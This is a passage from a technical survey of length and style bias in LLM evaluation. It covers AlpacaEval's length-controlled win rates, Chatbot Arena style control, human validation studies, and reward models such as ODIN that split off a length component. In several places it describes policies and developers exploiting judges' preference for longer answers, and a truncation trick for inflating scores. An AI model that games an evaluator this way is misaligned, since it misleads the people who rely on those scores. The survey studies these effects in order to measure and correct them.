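| 0.4 | 0 | 59.9% | 59.9% |
| 0.8 | −0.4 | 59.9% | 69.0% |

More instructions of the same kind wouldn't help, so the penalty has to decide. Let $\lambda_\theta$ and $\lambda_\phi$ be the strengths of the penalties on the two squared coefficients. If both are weak, the regression picks the pair that minimizes $\lambda_\theta\theta^2 + \lambda_\phi\phi^2$ among those with a sum of 0.4, which gives

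$$\theta = 0.4 \times \frac{\lambda_\phi}{\lambda_\theta + \lambda_\phi}$$

With equal penalties, the model term gets half of the sum and the length-controlled rate is 55.0%. If only the length coefficient is penalized, the model term gets all of the sum and the length-controlled rate equals the raw one. No choice of penalties produces the first row, because $\theta$ is always between 0 and 0.4. So if the model would lose at equal length, the regression can't show it. The penalty that stops developers from gaming the metric by truncating outputs also limits how far length control can lower the win rate of a uniformly wordy model.

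Real answers are rarely so uniform in length. When Dubois and colleagues told the baseline model to give as much detail as possible, the adjustment removed most of the resulting advantage, so the lengths must have varied enough for the regression to find an effect. But length can also vary with skill. A model may write especially long answers to coding questions and also be especially good at coding. The length coefficient would then include some of the effect of its coding skill, which the correction would remove. The difficulty term prevents this only to the extent that the same instructions are easy or hard for other models.

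Even when the coefficient is accurate, the adjusted rate can be an extrapolation. If a model's answers are all between one and three standard deviations longer than the baseline's, the data include no comparisons between answers of equal length. The predicted win rate at equal length then depends on the assumed tanh curve, which is nearly flat over the observed length differences but steep near zero. It would be more reliable to have the same model answer each instruction at several lengths and fit one length coefficient to all the comparisons. AlpacaEval instead treats a model told to be brief and the same model told to be detailed as separate entries, each with its own coefficients.

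### Style control in leaderboards of human votes

Chatbot Arena, which the research group LMSYS launched in 2023, ranks models by human votes. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The ordinary leaderboard fits a Bradley-Terry model to these battles, with one strength per language model. In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control, which adds features of the answers to the same regression:

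$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \sigma\Big(s_A - s_B + \sum_{k} w_k z_k\Big)$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the strengths of the two models, $z_k$ is the difference between their answers in feature $k$, and $w_k$ is the weight of that feature. The regression fits all strengths and weights together by minimizing the average prediction loss over all battles. The style-controlled leaderboard then ranks models by their strengths alone, which amounts to predicting votes between answers with identical style.

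LMSYS controlled for length in tokens and for the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists in Markdown, the markup that chat interfaces turn into formatted text. For a feature with values $f_A$ and $f_B$, the difference is

$$z = \text{normalize}\left(\frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}\right)$$

Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 0.02 before normalization, and answers of 40 and 20 tokens by 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens in both cases. AlpacaEval's formula would treat the two gaps alike. The curves themselves are more similar than they look, because

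$$\frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B} = \tanh\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{f_A}{f_B}\right)$$

Both methods put length through a tanh, but AlpacaEval starts from the absolute difference and Chatbot Arena from the ratio.

The fitted weights show that length had by far the largest effect:

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and Markdown | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
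| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

For two otherwise evenly matched answers, a one-unit increase in the normalized length difference raises the chance of winning from 50% to 56.2%. The weight for lists falls from 0.111 to 0.031 when the regression also includes length, probably because answers with more lists tend to be longer, so the list weight includes some of the effect of length when length is left out. The length weight may likewise include some of the effect of completeness, which the regression omits.

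Style control changed the ranks of several well-known models:

| Model | Ordinary rank | Length controlled | Markdown controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

Claude 3 Opus gained more from controlling Markdown than from controlling length, even though length has the larger weight. A model's gain depends on both the weight and how much its style differs from its rivals', and Opus presumably used much less formatting than its rivals.

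Unlike AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena estimates one length weight for all models, but a dependable estimate still requires each model's length to vary from one answer to the next. Facing opponents of different lengths helps only a little. A model that always writes 500 tokens faces some opponents that write 200 and others that write 900, so its length difference varies from battle to battle. But if every model always wrote answers of its own fixed length, the log ratio of two lengths would be a difference between two constants, one for each model, and the strengths $s_A$ and $s_B$ could absorb it. Only the slight curve of the tanh would then separate length from strength.

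The correction also means something different when people cast the votes. A researcher can argue that an automatic judge favors long answers more than people do, and that the correction brings its judgments closer to theirs. But the votes on Chatbot Arena are already people's preferences. A style-controlled rank predicts which model would win if the answers had the same style. This is useful for comparing abilities but isn't a better measure of what visitors liked. LMSYS warns that its analysis is observational, and gives the example of an answer to a reasoning question that is both longer and better because it explains its steps. The group said it hoped to address such cases with randomized trials on the effects of length and formatting.

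### Arena and Arena-Hard since 2024

Chatbot Arena later left LMSYS and became a company, first called LMArena and now Arena. It has released the code behind its leaderboards as a package called Arena-Rank, which includes the Bradley-Terry extension for style features. Style control was once an optional extra, but the tracking site LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* lists the style-controlled version of the text leaderboard from October 28, 2026 as the default view. Scale AI runs a competing leaderboard of human votes, and its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) also has a section on style control.

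The list of features has also grown. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added the number of emojis and five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive, because recent models had become more emotionally expressive. In May 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the company began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into battles partway through. Voters in these battles favored the answer on the left and models from the same organization as the model that had written the earlier turns. Arena added a feature for each bias to the regression for its text, vision, search and document leaderboards.

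Arena doesn't assume that the weights from ordinary chat apply everywhere. In August 2025, it noticed that style affected votes about search results differently, so it made the ordinary Bradley-Terry ranking the search leaderboard's default again while it studied those effects.

Arena-Hard-Auto is an automatic benchmark of difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) describes its original form, in which a judge compares each model's answers to 500 prompts with those of an early GPT-4. The judge sees each pair in both orders, which gives 1,000 verdicts per model. The benchmark's style control uses the same regression as Chatbot Arena's but measures the density of headers, bold passages and lists instead of their number, so an answer doesn't count as more heavily formatted just because it is long.

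Weights shared across models describe the average model, so they can overcorrect one with an unusual style. In an experiment with Llama 3.1 70B, telling the model to give as much detail as possible raised its uncontrolled score from 44.5 to 53.5, but its style-controlled score fell slightly, from 41.7 to 39.8. Telling it to use as much Markdown as possible barely changed the uncontrolled score, which rose to 44.9, but lowered the controlled score to 34.9. The regression subtracted several points for the extra formatting even though the judge had given the model almost no credit for it.

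A newer version, Arena-Hard v2.0, has 500 difficult prompts, mainly on programming, math and logic, and 250 creative writing prompts. Researchers still use it and AlpacaEval in 2026, but often with other judges. According to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, the official AlpacaEval leaderboard hasn't changed since December 2024, and results judged by GPT-4.1, a newer option in the toolkit, aren't comparable with those on the leaderboard. The length coefficients and instruction difficulties used in length control describe one judge's verdicts, so a researcher who switches judges has to estimate them again.

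Developers are also retiring the closed models that these benchmarks used as judges. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) offers both benchmarks in one open-source package that works with any judge. By default, the judge gets a short instruction meant to reduce bias and grades each answer from 0 to 10. The package then converts the difference in grades into a probability, so a two-point lead counts as a 64.6% chance of winning. Lushtaku and colleagues warn that these scores can't be compared directly with the published leaderboards.

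## How well length-controlled win rates track human judgment

Nobody can directly check a length-controlled win rate, because it predicts the outcome of comparisons that never took place. Dubois and colleagues tested it indirectly by comparing its ranking of models with the ranking from human votes on Chatbot Arena, and by measuring how much a model's score still changed when they told the model to write more or less.

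### The 2024 validation

AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena had 38 models in common. The Spearman correlation between two rankings is 1 if the order is the same and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Dubois and colleagues found a correlation with Chatbot Arena of 0.94 for raw win rates and 0.98 for length-controlled ones. For $n$ models without ties, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

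where $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. With 38 models, a correlation of 0.94 means that the two rankings typically disagree about a model's position by 3.8 places (the root mean square of the differences). A correlation of 0.98 means a typical disagreement of 2.2 places. That is a real improvement, but it could partly be luck. The bootstrap p-value for the difference was 0.07, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05.

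The correction mostly helped proprietary models, which tended to write shorter answers. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 rose 20 places as its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%. A small open model based on Mistral, which used DPO and best-of-16 selection, fell eight places as its rate went from 34.9% to 30.0%. Before the correction, it had implausibly scored more than twice as high as GPT-4. Dubois and colleagues note that one would expect this pattern if developers of open models had been exploiting AlpacaEval's length bias.

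Gameability fell from about 25% to 10%. Each cell in the table gives a model's raw win rate, followed by its length-controlled one:

| Model | Told to be brief | Neither instruction | Told to give detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 23.0 | 18.3 → 23.7 | 24.6 → 23.2 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 9.4 → 21.6 | 15.8 → 30.2 | 23.2 → 33.8 |
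| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 → 15.8 | 9.2 → 19.3 | 12.8 → 22.0 |

The correction worked almost perfectly for Mixtral and much less well for Claude 2.1, whose detailed version still scored 12 points higher than its brief one. Before the correction, the detailed version of Claude 2.1 beat the ordinary GPT-4 of June 2023 by 8.6 points, and afterward the two were level. Some of the remaining differences may be legitimate, since a model told to be brief can leave out things the reader needs.

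### Simpler corrections and the truncation test

Users of AlpacaEval had proposed two simpler ways to correct for length. The length-normalized win rate is the raw win rate divided by a function of the average difference in length. Dubois and colleagues tried several functions and got the best results with a scaled logistic curve. The length-balanced win rate is the equally weighted average of two win rates, one for the model's answers that are longer than the baseline's and one for those that are shorter.

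| Metric | Gameability | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Points gained by truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | about 25% | 0.94 | 0.0 |
| Length-controlled | 10% | 0.98 | 8.5 |
| Length-normalized | 15% | 0.96 | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 15% | 0.95 | 40.8 |

The last column comes from a test of the truncation trick that the penalty on the length coefficient is meant to prevent. Dubois and colleagues cut nearly all of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and left intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The altered set of answers had a raw win rate of 3.7%, and a length-controlled rate of 25.9% without the penalty and 12.2% with it. The penalty therefore removed most of the inflation, but the length-controlled rate was still over three times the raw rate.

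Length balancing did far worse because a small group of answers can count for half of the score. Suppose a developer truncates 785 of the 805 answers and leaves 20 excellent ones that are slightly longer than the baseline's. If the truncated answers win 1% of their comparisons and the others win 90%, the raw win rate is 3.2% and the length-balanced rate is 45.5%. The metric is also noisy for a model whose answers haven't been manipulated but are almost always longer than the baseline's, because its score depends heavily on the few shorter ones.

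Length normalization was the hardest to cheat because it only rescales the raw win rate, and doubling 3.7% still gives a low score. Dubois and colleagues preferred the regression because it did slightly better on the other two measures and its results behave like win rates. But the difference between correlations of 0.96 and 0.98 is small for 38 models, so the regression's interpretation is a stronger reason to prefer it than its correlation with human votes.

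### Human verdicts at matched length

Hu and colleagues object that the regression tries to remove the effect of length after length has already influenced the verdict. Their benchmark, AdapAlpaca, is meant to avoid this by comparing answers whose lengths fall in the same 200-word range. These answers should have similar information mass and differ mainly in desirability.

Hu and colleagues tested both approaches with 25 raters who worked or did research in the technology industry. Three models answered the 805 instructions when prompted to be brief, to be detailed, or to be detailed, relevant and logical. Hu and colleagues call the last prompt "Quality Enhancement". The raters compared these answers with the ordinary AlpacaEval baseline and then with the matched-length baseline, seeing each pair in random positions on the screen. The instructions were divided into eight parts, with five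 raters assigned to each.

| Model and instruction | Raters, ordinary baseline | Length-controlled win rate | Raters, matched length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, brief | 10.81 | 35.16 | 29.56 |
| GPT-4, detailed | 61.61 | 54.13 | 56.02 |
| GPT-4, Quality Enhancement | 66.70 | 49.37 | 58.88 |
| Llama 3 70B, brief | 5.67 | 25.73 | 7.24 |
| Llama 3 70B, detailed | 46.12 | 38.62 | 41.99 |
| Llama 3 70B, Quality Enhancement | 53.48 | 42.59 | 51.63 |
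| Qwen1.5 72B, brief | 9.24 | 31.03 | 8.56 |
| Qwen1.5 72B, detailed | 45.52 | 38.50 | 39.97 |
| Qwen1.5 72B, Quality Enhancement | 46.61 | 40.62 | 43.18 |

Hu and colleagues compare the first two columns and conclude that the length-controlled win rate is badly misaligned with human preferences. The two differ by 24 points for GPT-4's brief answers, but they measure different things. Raters preferred a brief answer to a full-length one 10.81% of the time, which is what a developer needs to know before releasing a model that writes such answers. The length-controlled rate predicts what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long, so it should be higher whenever being brief makes an answer less likely to be preferred.

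The raters' verdicts at matched length are a better test of that prediction. In those comparisons, GPT-4's brief answers had a win rate of 29.56%, less than 6 points below the length-controlled rate. Over all nine rows, the average gap between the length-controlled rate and the raters' verdicts falls from 13.6 points with the ordinary baseline to 8.3 points at matched length, which means that much of the apparent error comes from the choice of comparison.

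The criticism is still partly valid. For the brief answers of Llama 3 and Qwen1.5, the length-controlled rate is 18 and 22 points above the matched-length verdicts, which looks like overcorrection in favor of brevity. Part of this gap may come from AdapAlpaca, because GPT-4 wrote a different set of baseline answers for each length range. The baseline answers in the shortest range average 146 words, so a two-sentence reply still competes with a much longer one. GPT-4's own brief answers had a win rate of only 29.56% against other short answers by GPT-4, whereas equally good sets would have split the votes evenly. At equal lengths, the brief answers would probably have done better than in the last column, but the published figures don't show by how much.

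The correction also seems to have penalized some good long answers too heavily. At matched length, raters preferred GPT-4's answers under the Quality Enhancement prompt 58.88% of the time. The length-controlled rate was 49.37%, so a developer who relied on it would have concluded that the prompt only made the answers longer.

Hu and colleagues also computed both win rates for the baseline answers that GPT-4 had written for AdapAlpaca. Since one model wrote all of them, and also wrote the ordinary baseline, a perfect length correction should give rates near 50% unless the required length made the answers better or worse:

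| Average length (words) | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 146 | 20.7 | 43.8 |
| 355 | 47.3 | 47.4 |
| 541 | 62.6 | 51.0 |
| 708 | 71.2 | 54.3 |
| 913 | 67.0 | 36.2 |

The correction works well up to about 700 words, shrinking a 50-point range in win rates to about 10 points, but breaks down for longer answers. The longest answers won 67% of their comparisons, 4 points less than the next longest, but their length-controlled rate was 18 points lower than that group's. Hu and colleagues suggest that very long answers become less consistent, which fits the slight fall in the raw rate but can't explain the much larger fall in the corrected rate. More likely, the regression had few comparisons between answers of similar length and extrapolated badly from the others.

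### What agreement with human votes can validate

The correlation of 0.98 is between predicted preferences for equally long answers and human votes on answers of whatever length the models produced. People favor long answers too, so even a perfect measure of preference at equal length would disagree with some of Chatbot Arena's rankings.

AlpacaEval's documentation, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *alpaca_eval*, reports that when one answer was clearly longer, crowd workers preferred it 64% of the time, and three GPT-4 judges using AlpacaEval's own prompts preferred it 65% to 68% of the time. Always picking the longer answer matched the majority of the workers on 62.2% of comparisons, while a single worker matched the majority of the others on 65.7%. In the study by Hu and colleagues, GPT-4's detailed answers had a win rate 50.8 points higher than its brief ones with human raters and 49.9 points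 higher with the judge.

Removing the effect of length brings the judge's ranking closer to the human one, which is odd if judges and people favor length about equally. The best explanation is probably that competing models had learned to exploit the judge, which is the reason Dubois and colleagues give for correcting the leaderboard. Length control would then help by lowering those models' scores, even if the judge's original length bias was no worse than a person's.

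Human votes with style held fixed are closer than ordinary votes to what length-controlled win rates are supposed to predict. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* applied style control to Chatbot Arena votes on difficult English prompts and compared several benchmarks with the resulting ranking. Length-controlled AlpacaEval had a correlation of 0.88 with this ranking, lower than its correlation with ordinary votes. The reason is unclear, because the ranking also used harder prompts than AlpacaEval does. Arena-Hard, which draws its prompts from Chatbot Arena, reached 0.99 with the same style control applied to its own scores.

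Rank correlation also can't reveal errors in the size of a win rate. If a correction lowered every model's win rate by 10 points, the ranking would stay the same. Dubois and colleagues reran a small leaderboard with three judges. The five models ranked in the same order each time, but the win rate of the June 2023 GPT-4 ranged from 20.5% to 34.3%.

A judge can rank models well and still be unreliable on individual answers. In AlpacaEval's documentation, one GPT-4 judge agreed with the majority of crowd workers on only 69% of comparisons, yet its ranking of nine models correlated at 0.97 with the human ranking. Errors on single answers mostly cancel out over hundreds of instructions. They may not when a developer uses the same judge to choose training data, because the policy can learn to produce the kinds of answers that the judge overrates. A high length-controlled win rate therefore doesn't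 prove that a model's answers contain anything useful.

### Comparing similar models

Many researchers use the metric to compare two versions of one model, before and after some new kind of training. Neither the 38-model correlation nor the gameability test says much about how well it does this. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) compared several training methods on Llama 3.1 8B, using GPT-4o as the judge. Against an early GPT-4, the model's scores before and after ordinary DPO were:

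| Llama 3.1 8B | Average length (characters) | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 2,237 | 62.19 | 49.64 |
| After DPO | 2,173 | 54.12 | 66.40 |

DPO lowered the model's raw win rate by 8 points but raised its length-controlled win rate by 17, even though the average length hardly changed. The regression must have given the versions before and after DPO very different length coefficients. Tsai and colleagues don't explain the reversal, and we can't tell which result is right without human verdicts. Against GPT-4o, DPO raised the raw rate by 2 points and the length-controlled rate by 5.

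Their experiments on Mistral 7B have a different problem. After three rounds of an iterative form of DPO, the model's answers averaged 7,506 characters, more than five times their original length. Against GPT-4o, its raw win rate was 18.53% and its length-controlled rate 18.44%. The rates may be so close because the extra length had no effect on the judge. But if nearly all the answers were much longer than GPT-4o's, the regression couldn't have measured the effect of length, and the agreement would mean very little.

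Tsai and colleagues also warn that AlpacaEval's standard error for the length-controlled rate understates the uncertainty. In their experiments it was at most 0.26 points, compared with up to 1.9 for the raw rate. It reflects the fit of the regression and leaves out the uncertainty from testing on a limited sample of instructions. A researcher who used it to compare models would treat a one-point lead as real when it could easily be noise.

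Even different models are hard to rank when they are close in quality. In April 2024, *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* used only the 20 highest-ranked Chatbot Arena models that were also on AlpacaEval and found a correlation of 0.92 for the length-controlled win rate. This corresponds to a typical disagreement of 2.3 places, which is almost the same as among 38 models but matters more in a list of 20.

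The same paper introduced separability, the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. MT-Bench's ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with the human one, but the benchmark separated only 22.6% of pairs. The length-controlled AlpacaEval separated 83.2% and Arena-Hard 87.4%. The team that built Arena-Hard made this comparison and had an interest in the result.

Raju, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge*, repeated the test a few months later with ten newer models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. AlpacaEval separated 73.3% of the 45 pairs, and its agreement score with Chatbot Arena was 64.4%. That score counts +1 for each pair that both leaderboards rank with confidence in the same order, −1 for each pair they rank with confidence in opposite orders, and 0 for the rest. Since Chatbot Arena separated every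 pair, the two percentages imply that AlpacaEval matched the human order on 31 pairs, reversed it on two and failed to separate 12. AlpacaEval's main weakness in this test was therefore that it often couldn't separate two models.

### Newer models and replacement benchmarks

The official leaderboard contains no models from 2025 or 2026, so its published results can't show whether the metric separates current models. It probably separates them less well, because the baseline is still a GPT-4 version from 2023 and the benchmark becomes less sensitive as models beat that baseline more often. Suppose two models differ in strength by 0.2 on the log-odds scale. If the weaker one wins 50% of its comparisons, the stronger one wins 55.0%, a difference of 2.8 times the standard error of a single win rate on 805 instructions. If the weaker one wins 90%, the stronger one wins 91.7%, a difference of only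 1.6 standard errors.

The top scores on the old leaderboard are also hard to trust. According to Klu, several of the best ordinary entries in the final update were built on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, and had length-controlled win rates of 75% to 79%. GPT-4o had 57.5% in a snapshot from July 2024. A tuned model of that size is unlikely to have been better than GPT-4o in general. The developers may have tuned their models to the preferences of judges like AlpacaEval's, and correcting for length doesn't remove the effect of preferences unrelated to length.

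Klu calls AlpacaEval stale and considers Arena-Hard-Auto and the human votes on Arena to be better maintained. Arena-Hard costs about \$20 per model, compared with \$10 for AlpacaEval. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) describes Arena-Hard as particularly suitable for strong models with subtle differences in quality. *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports length-controlled win rates alongside Arena-Hard and MT-Bench results. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) still justifies using the length-controlled rate by its correlation with Chatbot Arena. Dubois and colleagues measured that correlation on the models of early 2024.

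That correlation was also measured with only one judge and one baseline, as Tsai and colleagues point out about their own use of GPT-4o. In Arena-Hard's early tests, its ranking of the 20 models had a correlation of 0.93 with human votes when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, but 0.77 with Claude 3 Opus and 0.71 with Llama 3 70B. Combining GPT-4 Turbo with Gemini 1.5 Pro raised the correlation to 0.97. A researcher who replaces a retired judge therefore needs to compare the new rankings with human votes again, as well as refitting the length coefficients.

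## Reward models with separate length and quality components

Length-controlled win rates correct for length when evaluating a finished model, but the reward model used to train it may still favor long answers. Several methods therefore split the reward model into two parts. One part learns what length can explain about the annotators' choices, and the other learns the rest. Developers then discard the length part, or limit its influence, before training the policy.

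### A small model that absorbs the length signal

In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen and colleagues used a product of experts, a technique that multiplies the probabilities from several models and rescales the result. Their main expert was a reward model with 7 billion parameters, and their bias expert had 560 million. Suppose that the main expert gives the chosen answer a probability of $p_m$ and the bias expert gives it $p_b$. The combined probability is

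$$\frac{p_m\,p_b}{p_m\,p_b + (1-p_m)(1-p_b)} = \sigma(\Delta_m + \Delta_b)$$

where $\Delta_m$ and $\Delta_b$ are the two experts' score gaps between the chosen and rejected answers. Multiplying the probabilities is the same as adding the gaps.

The bias expert changes how much the main expert learns from each pair. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, the update to the main expert's score gap is proportional to one minus the combined probability of the annotator's choice. If the bias expert gives the longer answer a lead of 2 and the main expert scores both answers equally, this factor is $1 - \sigma(2) \approx 0.12$ when the annotator chose the longer answer and $1 - \sigma(-2) \approx 0.88$ when the annotator chose the shorter one. Without the bias expert, it would be 0.5 in both cases. The main expert therefore learns mostly from pairs in which length predicts the wrong choice. Shen and colleagues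 apply the pairwise loss to the rescaled product, so their exact numbers would differ, but the principle is the same.

This loss has no term for length, so Shen and colleagues relied on the bias expert being too small to learn much besides length. They also gave it a higher learning rate, which favors simple patterns, and added random noise to its inputs, which obscures the words' meaning but not their number. They then discarded the bias expert and used only the main one to train the policy with PPO.

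The method reduced length bias but did not remove it. For three reward models, the pooled correlation between reward and length fell from 0.39 to 0.30, from 0.28 to 0.22 and from 0.18 to 0.15. In one set of PPO runs, ordinary training made answers 34% longer, while the new method made them 14% longer. Human raters gave the policy trained with the new method a 57.5% win rate over the ordinary PPO policy, counting ties as half a win. They judged only a limited number of answers.

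The bias expert may have learned more than length. When Shen and colleagues compared experts of several sizes, the bias expert's accuracy was always within one point of the main expert's. With 560 million parameters, the two predicted 56.4% and 57.1% of choices correctly. With 7.1 billion, they predicted 66.7% and 67.5%. On a closely related dataset, always picking the longer answer is right about 58% of the time, so a large bias expert must have learned a good deal about content, and a developer who discards it may lose some of what it learned.

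### The loss functions of ODIN

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, made the connection to length explicit. Their reward model, named after the god who gave up an eye for wisdom, has a single language model with two outputs, or heads. Each head is a vector of weights that turns the language model's internal features $h$ into a score:

$$r_Q(x,y) = W_Q h, \qquad r_L(x,y) = W_L h$$

The quality head $r_Q$ should ignore length, and the length head $r_L$ should track it. The ranking loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss applied to the sum of the two:

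$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\ln \sigma\Big(r_Q(x,y^+) + r_L(x,y^+) - r_Q(x,y^-) - r_L(x,y^-)\Big)$$

This is again a product of experts, but the experts now share almost all their parameters. By itself, the ranking loss doesn't separate anything, because the sum of two linear heads is just one linear head with weights $W_Q + W_L$. The split comes from a correlation loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_L = \big|\rho(r_Q, \mathrm{len})\big| - \rho(r_L, \mathrm{len})$$

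Here $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation between score and token count within a training batch. The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality head has no correlation with length and the length head is perfectly correlated with it. Developers discard the length head after training, but during training it can account for choices that length predicts, so the quality head doesn't have to.

The orthogonality loss pushes the two heads to read different directions in the features:

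$$\mathcal{L}_O = \big|W_Q W_L^\top\big|$$

The correlation and orthogonality losses leave a loophole. If $W_Q$ shrank to zero, the quality head would give every answer the same score and have no relationship with length. The length head would then do all the ranking. Chen and colleagues prevent this with weight normalization, which sets the size of a weight vector separately from its direction. The total loss is

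$$\mathcal{L}_R + \lambda_L\big[\mathcal{L}_L(y^+) + \mathcal{L}_L(y^-)\big] + \lambda_O \mathcal{L}_O$$

They set both $\lambda_L$ and $\lambda_O$ to 1. During reinforcement learning, only $r_Q$ provides the reward.

*CoLD* (2025) uses a similar division for process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution. Its main score is meant to have little correlation with step length, which a separate bias estimator is meant to capture in its output $b$. The combined reward is the main score multiplied by $\sigma(b)$. The training labels record whether each step is correct, so they don't reflect an annotator's taste for detail, although correct steps may still be longer or shorter on average than incorrect ones.

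### Results at matched length

Chen and colleagues trained ODIN on 22,065 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that people wrote and ranked. Both the reward model and the policy started from Vicuna-7B, an open chat model. They compared ODIN with an ordinary reward model trained on the same data:

| Reward model | Pooled correlation with length | Accuracy | Accuracy when the preferred answer was longer | Accuracy when it was shorter |
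|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.451 | 70.1% | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN without orthogonality loss | −0.05 | 70.1% | 83.3% | 44.8% |
| ODIN | −0.03 | 69.2% | 82.4% | 45.4% |

The correlation almost disappeared, and accuracy fell by less than a point. The orthogonality loss made little difference to the reward model, but Chen and colleagues report that it led to better policies.

Chen and colleagues then trained policies with PPO and with ReMax, a simpler algorithm that compares the reward for a sampled answer with the reward for the policy's most likely answer. GPT-4 compared each policy's answers to 300 open-ended prompts with those of the starting model, judging every pair in both orders. The researchers trained many versions of each policy and compared how score varied with average answer length. ODIN's best versions scored higher than the best alternatives at every average length of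 210 tokens or more, and the starting model averaged 220. The comparison was fairly demanding because the alternatives had a larger tuning budget and included runs with reward clipping and length penalties.

The human study compared ODIN policies with policies trained using the ordinary reward model and a length penalty, matched so that their answers were about the same length. Eight college students rated answers to 60 prompts in each comparison, with at least three ratings per answer pair. They preferred the ODIN policy in all five comparisons, at average lengths from 230 to 260 tokens, and its advantage grew with length. With only 60 prompts, a win rate has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so the consistent preference for ODIN is better evidence than the individual margins.

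In one example, a user asked for a proof that 3 + 5 = 9. The ODIN policy corrected the sum in 18 tokens. The PPO policy with a length penalty used 69, mostly to repeat the correction and offer more help.

### The bias that zero correlation leaves

The accuracies split by length are less encouraging than the correlation. When the preferred answer was shorter, ODIN picked it only 45.4% of the time, which is below chance. The gap between accuracy when the preferred answer was longer and accuracy when it was shorter fell from 47.5 points to 37.0, so about four fifths of it remained.

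Some gap is to be expected, so a better test is how often the reward model picks the longer answer. Annotators preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. If we ignore ties in length, the ordinary reward model picked it in

$$0.66 \times 0.868 + 0.34 \times (1 - 0.393) \approx 78\%$$

of pairs, and the same calculation for ODIN gives 73%. A reward model whose scores had almost no correlation with length still chose the longer answer more often than the annotators did.

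The likely reason is that Chen and colleagues computed the correlation across prompts. A training batch has 128 comparisons, mostly from different prompts. The correlation loss treats the 128 preferred answers as one group and the 128 rejected answers as another, so it hardly ever compares two answers to the same prompt. Suppose a reward model always scores the longer answer to a prompt one point higher than the shorter one, but gives slightly lower scores overall on prompts that need long answers:

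| Prompt | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 200 tokens, score 1 | 100 tokens, score 0 |
| B | 100 tokens, score 0 | 200 tokens, score 1 |
| C | 900 tokens, score 6/7 | 800 tokens, score −1/7 |
| D | 800 tokens, score −1/7 | 900 tokens, score 6/7 |

The correlation between score and length is zero among the preferred answers and zero among the rejected ones, yet the reward model scores the longer answer higher in every pair. Because the ranking loss does not depend on each prompt's average score, a reward model can satisfy the correlation loss by adjusting those averages while still scoring longer answers higher within each prompt.

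Even among answers to one prompt, zero correlation would only rule out a linear trend. If answers of 100, 200 and 300 tokens have scores of 1, 0 and 1, the correlation is zero, but a policy that writes 200 tokens can raise its reward by writing 300. Chen and colleagues also found rank correlations near zero, but these would miss a U-shaped relationship like this one too.

Orthogonal weights don't guarantee independence either. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features, the covariance between the two heads is

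$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_Q, r_L) = W_Q\, \Sigma\, W_L^\top$$

The orthogonality loss pushes $W_Q W_L^\top$ to zero, but this makes the covariance of the two scores zero only in special cases, such as when the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Suppose the quality head depends only on the number of examples in an answer and the length head depends only on the number of sentences. The weight vectors are then orthogonal, but answers with more examples usually have more sentences, so the two scores rise together. Training also adjusts the features, and Chen and colleagues expect the losses to work together to separate them, but they don't prove it.

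Finally, training a reward model controls its correlation with length only on the answers in the training data. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, trained ODIN on WebGPT comparisons and got a rank correlation with length of −0.07. On two other datasets, used to test generalization, the correlations were 0.10 and 0.23. When they replaced Vicuna-7B with its 13-billion-parameter version, ODIN lowered the correlation only from 0.27 to 0.23. A policy also produces new kinds of answers as it trains, so a correlation measured before policy training may not last.

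One way to avoid pooling across prompts is to use relative length. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) labels each training pair by whether the chosen answer is longer than the rejected one, and uses this label as the bias to remove. On the benchmark RM-Bench, the resulting reward model's scores had a 0.468 correlation with length, the lowest of the methods compared. ODIN's ordinary baseline had a lower correlation on OpenAssistant, but the two correlations were computed on different answers, and neither measures how a reward model treats two answers to the same prompt.

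### Fitting a curve to the bias

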